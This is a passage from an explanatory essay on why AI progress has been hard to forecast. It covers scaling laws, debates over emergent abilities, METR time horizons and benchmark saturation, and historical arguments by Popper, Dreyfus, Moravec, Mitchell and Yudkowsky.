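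The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion pieces of text, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 2.00. (GPT-3 trained on different text, so this is only an illustration.) The shortage of text added about four times as much to the total as the limited size of the network. Hoffmann and his colleagues tested this conclusion with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

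These laws are less solid than the word "law" suggests. In 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and his colleagues, whose results replaced that recipe, traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had not adjusted to the length of each run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, fitted the Hoffmann team's formula to a partial reconstruction of their data and got different constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original models well, but that its predictions for larger models get less accurate as the gap in compute grows.

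### Why the loss did not reveal the abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that developers could predict the loss of a large model but not what it would be able to do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the version with 13 billion and 80 per cent for the version with 175 billion.

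The loss did not signal the improvement in arithmetic because it is an average over every kind of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic. Suppose one piece of text in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The loss on those pieces falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00002. Ganguli and his colleagues compare this with the weather, where daily temperatures vary much more than seasonal averages.

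Predicting an ability also requires somebody to think of testing for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right wording could get it to discuss anything. Developers may not know most of what a finished model can do, so they could hardly have listed its abilities before training it.

### Reports of sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the scores of the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

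| Ability | Model and parameters | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better at maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
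| Doing better at adding 8-digit numbers by writing out the working, after training to do so | LaMDA, 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Word in Context, a test of word meanings, had already misled specialists. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example of the task. Its developers suggested that its design or the way it was trained might be the cause, and proposed a network that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with neither of these changed, though it was much larger than GPT-3.

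The last row shows that the compute needed for an ability is not fixed. Writing out the working began to help with 8-digit sums at about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for 4- and 5-digit sums. The comparison is loose, because researchers had trained the smaller model specifically for addition. Still, a forecaster who had plotted only GPT-3's scores would have missed this method, which needed far less compute. Wei and his colleagues warn that better data or training could make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

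### A ten-step answer

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the jumps in ability to the way researchers had scored the answers. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability p^L. A scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers then turns a steady improvement in p into a steep rise in the score.

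For an answer with ten steps, the figures are:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Whole answer right | Length of answer with an even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 69 steps |

The score for individual steps would rise from 8.0 to 9.9, which looks like modest progress, but a grader who marked only whole answers would see the model go from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

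Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step gets about one ten-step answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote more test problems for the GPT-3 family, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance at arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits instead of marking whole answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

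Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump without any long answers. A model gets the mark if it assigns the right option the highest probability, so a rise in that probability from 24 to 26 per cent can turn a failure into a success. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on such tests disappeared when Schaeffer and his colleagues used the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under these two kinds of marking, by whole answers and by the top choice. Schaeffer and his colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing suitable scoring rules.

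The model of independent steps is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and his colleagues say. A program that has not learned to carry will make several mistakes in the same sum, and a program that checks its work can correct an early mistake. Both effects would make whole answers right more often than the table indicates.

### Whether users care about the steps

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied that only the right answer matters in a task like arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* He has a point, since a customer has no use for an invoice with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A model can therefore become useful suddenly even when its accuracy on each step improves slowly, and its usefulness is what surprised people.

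That doesn't refute Schaeffer, because a forecaster who measured accuracy on each step might still have predicted the usefulness. How accurate that prediction would be depends on the length of the task. For a task of 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.98 per step gives a 13 per cent chance of complete success, and 0.99 gives 37 per cent. An error of one percentage point in forecasting the accuracy per step would therefore produce an error of more than 20 percentage points in the forecast of complete success.

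Wei and his colleagues had also found in 2022 that, on six tasks with sudden jumps in score, the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models while their scores stayed flat. But they could not use this to predict at what size the scores would rise. In Quanta Magazine, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a similar criticism of Schaeffer's paper, saying that it does not explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

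Some jumps also seem real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No scoring rule will show partial success when the network has too few layers to solve the problem. But the problem is artificial, and ordinary tasks may not have such sharp requirements.

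Chance may explain other sudden jumps in ability. A network's connection strengths start at random values, and in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same small networks on addition many times from different starting values. At many sizes, the trained networks fell into two groups, one good at longer sums and one bad, with few in between. Anyone who trained just one network of each size might have seen a jump where a larger one happened to land in the good group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds that abilities can appear abruptly, and at random times, within a single training run, when the network learns which earlier pieces of text to use for the task. The chance of success rises with size, so a researcher who trained enough copies could predict the odds. But companies usually train their largest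 model only once, and these experiments used networks of at most 410 million parameters.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known prediction by a developer. Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its private code by fitting a curve to the losses of small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

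OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, using a set of short problems called HumanEval. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which distinguishes a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a hundred, while an ordinary score would put both near zero. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest one.

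OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It can therefore predict how quickly a weak ability will improve, but not when an ability that no small model has shown will appear. The report also describes no advance prediction for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent of candidates and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in about the bottom 10 per cent.

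In a test called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was a good idea when the outcome is misleading, as when a foolish bet happens to win. Larger models had been doing worse at it than smaller ones, and extending that trend would have predicted an even worse result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

### Later attempts to predict task scores

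*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth relationship between the loss and the score for only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped, fell as the loss improved, went up and down, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The details of the experiment also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

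Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Working at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that a simple power law linked the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks to the compute used in training, as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stayed fixed. Earlier researchers had usually predicted loss from compute and then the score from loss, which compounded the errors of the two steps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop, without a fixed formula. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve.

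The hopeful and gloomy results are compatible because the studies hold different things constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability if the training text stays the same, even when the network's design changes. But developers change the text, and much of their recent progress may have come from doing so. They also train models further after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute can differ widely at reasoning and following instructions, so it focuses on the score attainable with a given compute budget rather than the score a typical model will get.

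Most of these forecasts also extend only a short way ahead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests predictions over an 18-fold increase in compute. At the rate developers were increasing their compute until 2023, that would take less than two years. A forecast over that range would help a company decide whether to continue with an expensive model, but nobody in 2012 could have used one to predict what models would do in 2022.

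### METR's time horizon

Outsiders know when a company released a model but often not how much compute it used, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also uses release dates, with a measure that in principle has no top score. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

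| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two from later measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its analysis, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

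*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a little under a year later, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about three hours, and doubling every 89 days to about 15 hours. The measured horizon was 12 hours, much closer to the faster trend. But METR calculated that trend when most of the year was already over, so a forecaster in early 2025 would have needed to guess that the pace had changed.

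METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed down since Mythos Preview, and METR will need longer tasks to find out. These are expensive to make because somebody has to pay skilled people to do each one.

Most employers would also require far better than an even chance of success. Margondai and her colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who found that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of work. The risk compounds over minutes as it did over steps in the ten-step answer. On that model, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of about five hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's measured 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was only about three hours, so the constant-risk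 model probably overestimates how long a task the system can complete reliably.

The time horizon describes the kinds of task that METR tests and does not apply to housework. Robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Margondai and her colleagues cite.

### From near zero to nearly everything

Two recent benchmarks show that low scores give little warning of new abilities. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

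| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | At release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's features for managing its context |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
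| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, corrected set of 43 problems |

The ARC Prize Foundation published both September scores for ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. Both came from the same model, but the software around it handled its record of the game differently. The foundation treats the lower score, 62.7 per cent, as the figure to compare with earlier models, and even that is a rise of about 62 points in six months. With the other software, the model scored 99.9 per cent, so a good part of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game, which better software could fix without a new model.

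FrontierMath also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of the problems in the whole collection. A model that gives the right answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been a little too low. But corrections cannot explain a rise from about 5 to 97.6 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September 2026 that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

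Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4 took about 14 months. A forecaster could expect from that record that a new benchmark will saturate quickly, which would be better than treating a score of 0.5 per cent as a sign that the goal is far off. But the record is a poor basis for predicting the date, and it can't show what a system will be able to do outside the test.

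### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of researchers, also studied sudden progress in other technologies. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. If the record length for a bridge had been growing by 10 metres a year, a new bridge 1,000 metres longer than the last record would be a jump of about 100 years. The group called jumps of at least ten years substantial and jumps of at least a hundred years large.

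It examined 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had at least one large jump. The group counted ten events that had clearly caused a large jump, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far bigger than any before it.

These proportions are too high for technology in general because the researchers chose many of the trends after they or people who wrote to them suspected a jump. The result also depends on what they measured. Nuclear weapons were worth thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but the group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

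AI's history looks smoother by this standard. The group found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory. Even when programs improve steadily, the day one first beats the world champion can come as a shock. The group also found no ten-year jump in image recognition in 2012, despite that year's breakthrough in the photograph-sorting contest. But the contest had been running for only two years before that, so there was hardly a trend to compare the 2012 result with.

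## Arguments about why a named goal is hard to date

Scores and trends help forecasters predict progress once a method exists. When Warren Weaver proposed translation by computer in 1949, nobody had a program whose progress a forecaster could plot. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that predicted dates for goals set this early are bound to be unreliable, for reasons that have little to do with the forecaster's skill.

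### Popper and inventions nobody has made

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to refute theories of history, such as Marxism, that claim to know where society is heading. He gave this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
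3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of human history.

Popper defended the second premise by pointing out that people cannot already know what they will only discover later. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. The forecaster invents the wheel by describing its rim, spokes and axle to a friend who asks what a wheel is.

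People in 1990 could name a goal, such as a machine that holds a conversation, but they did not know which inventions were missing, so they could not estimate how long those would take. The transformer was one such invention, and anyone who could have described it precisely would already have invented it and had no need to forecast it.

This is as much a problem for distant dates as for near ones. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that to know AGI is decades away, one would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each is to find. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and writes about the dangers of AI.)

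A reader of his essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 before every roll, including the one that succeeds, because earlier rolls do not affect later ones. If one missing invention has a 5 per cent chance of turning up each year, a forecaster who knows this should give an average wait of twenty years every year until it arrives. Yet the chance that it will arrive within five years is always 23 per cent. Many of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected put AI about twenty years ahead, which fits this pattern, though a preference for round numbers could also explain it.

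The best reply to Popper is that people can often predict how fast something will improve without knowing how it will improve. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of forecast a non-causal model and cite Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a highly successful example.

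They also propose testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. The economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated the date of the next upheaval from the timing of past ones, such as the start of farming and of industry. But the industrial revolution could plausibly have begun in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had had little coal, so the dates look too accidental to extrapolate. Moore's law does better on this test, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while industrial civilisation continued.

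Popper had allowed for forecasts like these, because he accepted that a scientist could predict what would follow under stated conditions. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies rather than inevitable outcomes.

The history of AI fits this reply fairly well. Hans Moravec forecast the price of computing decades ahead, and people who dated AI from hardware came closer than many of their contemporaries. But nobody could deduce from the price of a chip that a program trained to predict text would learn to translate. Once developers had the transformer and enough data, they could predict a model's loss before training it. Popper's argument is therefore strongest while necessary inventions are still missing, but researchers cannot always tell whether any are. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal, for example, described the major obstacle as writing better programs for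 existing computers.

### Dreyfus and the man up a tree

A forecaster who doesn't know what steps remain may judge how far off a goal is by what programs can already do. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this approach had misled AI researchers from the start.

Dreyfus described a cycle of early success, high hopes and unexpected difficulty. One eminent scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that historians attributed the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program's creator had also wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.

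A chess program by Newell, Simon and a colleague lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. The only improvement Dreyfus could find in nine years was that machines had gone from playing badly on a small board to playing badly on a full-sized one. In 1957 another researcher promised that in about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. A more cautious estimate in 1959 was five years. Both deadlines had passed by the time Dreyfus wrote.

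Dreyfus blamed an assumption that all intelligent activities lie on one continuum, with existing programs at the low end. By the optimists' definition of progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the Moon. He argued that the programs succeeded where they could list the possibilities and check them. People handle open-ended situations differently, by noticing things without searching for them, picking out what is essential, and tolerating ambiguity. Someone betting on a horse can take into account that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, but no programmer could list every such fact in advance. Success at tasks with listable possibilities was therefore no evidence of progress on open-ended ones.

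He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers would get in each:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-for-word dictionaries, memory games | Programmable | Routine |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable | Routine |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat the champions at both games and prove new theorems |
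| Informal activities | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Programs do all three, with some errors |

Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. The programs of the 1960s did not grow into machines that could translate or converse. He also thinks that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, draw a related distinction between AI based on logic and problem solving and AI based on statistics and learning.

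Dreyfus went further in the 1965 paper, concluding that researchers could do nothing "directly toward building machines which will be intelligent", and that in the long run they would need machines that were not digital. Today's neural networks run on digital chips. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a device that processed information quite differently, but he was thinking of the chemistry of the brain, which would take far too long to calculate. A neural network is a much cruder simulation, and it was enough for language. He also denied that learning could solve the problem, because he thought learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked. Language models learned from text without anyone building those abilities in.

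In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four fields that Dreyfus had described as stagnating, all but problem solving. This judgment overrated machine translation. Fourteen months later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so problem solving is no longer an exception for at least one kind of problem.

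Hubert Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him, which was an early piece of luck for his critics. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused him of reviving an "old game" of inventing curious arguments about AI.

A more serious reply is that nobody can be sure at the time which successes lead toward the goal and which are dead ends. Deep Blue won with a faster and more selective version of the search that Shannon had described in 1950, so in chess the first step did lead to the goal, although it didn't lead to general intelligence. GPT-2 looked like a curiosity to many people, but GPT-3 was a larger version of it. A method that keeps improving when developers give it more compute is less likely to be a dead end, but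 researchers in 1965 had little opportunity to check this because their computers had so little power.

### Tasks that people find easy

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that people see and move without effort, and don't notice how complicated both are, because animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. Anyone who judges how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for them will therefore misjudge the order in which machines reach goals.

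Moravec's paradox still describes robots well. In 2026 programs can match the best young mathematicians, but no robot can be trusted to clear a stranger's table. The paradox fits perception less well, because networks could sort photographs almost as well as people by 2014, eleven years before the Olympiad result. As Armstrong and colleagues state the paradox, high-level reasoning needs very little computation and low-level skills need an enormous amount. But developers got good general reasoning only from models that took more compute to train than almost any earlier program.

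The supply of data may explain the order in which AI acquired abilities better than evolution does. The internet contains vast amounts of text and many labelled pictures, but hardly any records of what a hand feels while folding a shirt.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies common among AI researchers. They assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. They describe programs with words such as "understand" that overstate what the programs do. They also assume that intelligence depends only on the brain and not on the rest of the body. Mitchell argues that these fallacies make researchers overconfident and help to explain AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment.

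*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she spoke, gives the example of a program that extracts information from a text. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then assume it does what a human reader does. Like Dreyfus, she compared the field to alchemy. Discover Magazine quotes her call to replace alchemy with "a scientific understanding of intelligence".

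Mitchell named three technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. She was right, since all three were decades late. But OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after her paper appeared, while the housekeeping robot still hasn't arrived. Readers could therefore infer little from the delays about how much longer each technology would take.

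Her argument about the first fallacy has aged less well, at least as presented in a forum summary also called *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The summary gives GPT-3 as an example of narrow AI that was not a first step towards general intelligence. People still disagree about whether any machine has general intelligence, but the models that followed GPT-3 can converse, translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so "narrow" no longer describes them. They do this without a body, which suggests that conversation depends less on having one than housework does.

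The four fallacies also explain only why researchers predict dates that are too early. But soon after Mitchell published her paper in April 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do on several benchmarks.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Some people accept that AGI is hard to date but expect to recognise the signs when it is close. In his essay, Yudkowsky mainly argues against that expectation. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it.

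Yudkowsky concludes that people who see smoke mostly hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so it is socially safe to leave. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent. In his view, experts cannot see it coming until very late and any sign of it will be open to dispute, so people will never be able to all agree that it is near.

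His evidence for the first premise is historical. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The story is genuine, but it comes from Wilbur himself, who told it as an admission of his own mistake at a banquet in France in 1908. That was seven years after the conversation, and his success had made it a much better story.

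According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. This seems to come from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten per cent. That was early in 1939, nearly four years before the reactor worked. Experiments that spring, some of them Fermi's own, showed that splitting uranium releases the spare neutrons a chain reaction needs. Fermi had therefore guessed ten per cent before the crucial measurement, and he soon changed his mind. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said "fifty years", but admits that he didn't keep the citation.

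In a third case, Yudkowsky writes that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about getting energy by splitting atoms with the methods he knew.

An obvious objection is that people remember these stories because the experts were wrong. Someone could just as easily collect Herbert Simon's chess forecast, Good's dates and Elon Musk's promises about cars to argue that technology always comes late. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, and says that people who called flight decades away were right when it was decades away. He claims that an expert who doesn't see how to do something feels the same fifty years before it happens as two years before. A fair test would need every such statement, including the correct ones, but he offers only three cases.

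His better argument is that the feeling persists because researchers at the frontier always work on what is barely possible with current tools, which always feels hard. He estimated in 2017 that one student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. An expert who judges how far away a goal is by how hard the work is today doesn't account for this improvement.

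Yudkowsky also once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Despite the panel's hesitation, both forecasts seem to have held, although programs reached 90 per cent on the schemas in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

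The claim that any sign will be disputed has held up well. Part of the reason, Yudkowsky explains, is that people misjudge how much intelligence tasks need, so the first impressive ones that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success is then partly evidence of progress in AI and partly evidence that the task needed less intelligence than people thought, as with Deep Blue and chess.

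*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but no agreement on its meaning followed. In surveys in 2026, some researchers said AGI already existed and others said it was decades away, though the surveys defined AGI differently.

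Yudkowsky did not foresee, though, that an AI could seem smart in conversation before AGI arrived. He listed three things that would persuade leading scientists that AGI was imminent. One was an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which he equated with the AI "actually being an AGI already". A reader later asked in the essay's comments whether ChatGPT therefore counted as AGI. Most experts think it did not.

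He also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become acceptable only very shortly before the end. Several company leaders now publicly give shorter estimates. Either the fear of embarrassment was weaker than he thought, or the end is near. His argument implies that people will not agree on which explanation is right.

### Surprise in hindsight

How people look back on events may explain part of the puzzle. In a classic experiment published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who read only the account gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average. Students who also read that the British had won put that chance at well over half. Those who read instead that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory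 a higher chance than those who read only the account.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other people who didn't know it would, but the bias remained. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to remember their estimates, they tended to recall higher probabilities than they had actually given for events they believed had happened.

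Hindsight bias can explain why people's astonishment at AI looks so odd afterwards, but not why they were astonished, since the bias makes people feel less surprised. Someone reading the 2017 transformer paper today knows that it led to ChatGPT, and can easily wonder how specialists missed its importance. In 2017 it was one of thousands of papers on machine learning, many of which also reported better results. As Yudkowsky says, people living through events do not know which signs will turn out to matter.

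Selection effects also exaggerate the contrast. People remember the stories that came closest to the present, and journalists have more reason to interview a professor whose life's work a chatbot has overturned than one who was unfazed. Comparing the best old predictions with the reactions of the most startled experts makes AI look both better foreseen and more surprising than it was.

Some people did expect roughly what happened, but others took little notice of them. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction within weeks of reading about Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, and applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. In AI, Sam Bowman saw where larger models were leading, and some Google employees wanted the company to invest heavily in neural networks in 2012.

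But a large enough crowd will always contain someone who turns out to be right. If the 95 dated forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected had been spread evenly over fifty years, nine or ten would have fallen within two and a half years of the true date, whatever it was. Crediting the minority with foresight requires knowing their reasons and whether anyone could have picked them out beforehand. Szilard had worked out a mechanism and Bowman had watched the benchmark results come in, which are both better grounds for credit than a lucky date.

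Faulty memory cannot fully explain the surprise. Since 2021, forecasters have written down their probabilities before the results came in, and several groups gave low odds to what happened.

### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke had sorted such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future*. A "failure of nerve" happens when forecasters have all the relevant facts but cannot accept what follows from them. One of his examples was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. A "failure of imagination" happens when forecasters reason correctly from the known facts but do not allow for vital ones that nobody has discovered. Clarke put Rutherford in this group.

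Some errors about AI are easy to classify as failures of nerve or of imagination. In 2022, Hypermind forecasters expected a lower MMLU score than published methods could already reach. They had the facts, so their error was a failure of nerve. Dreyfus knew the programs of 1965 thoroughly and was right about their limits, but his was a failure of imagination because he didn't allow for a way of learning language that nobody had yet found.

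The language researchers of 2018 are harder to classify. They had the transformer, but nobody had yet trained one as large as GPT-3, and opinions differ on whether GPT-3's abilities could have been predicted from what was known. Fischhoff's experiments with students suggest that someone who knows the outcome will tend to think the facts were sufficient to predict it, and will accuse the researchers of lacking nerve.

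Clarke's scheme also doesn't explain the errors of Simon and Good, who had plenty of nerve and imagination but named dates that were far too early. Clarke was mainly arguing with people who called things impossible. His own date for HAL was too early as well, because he could imagine the machine in detail but not the obstacles to building it.
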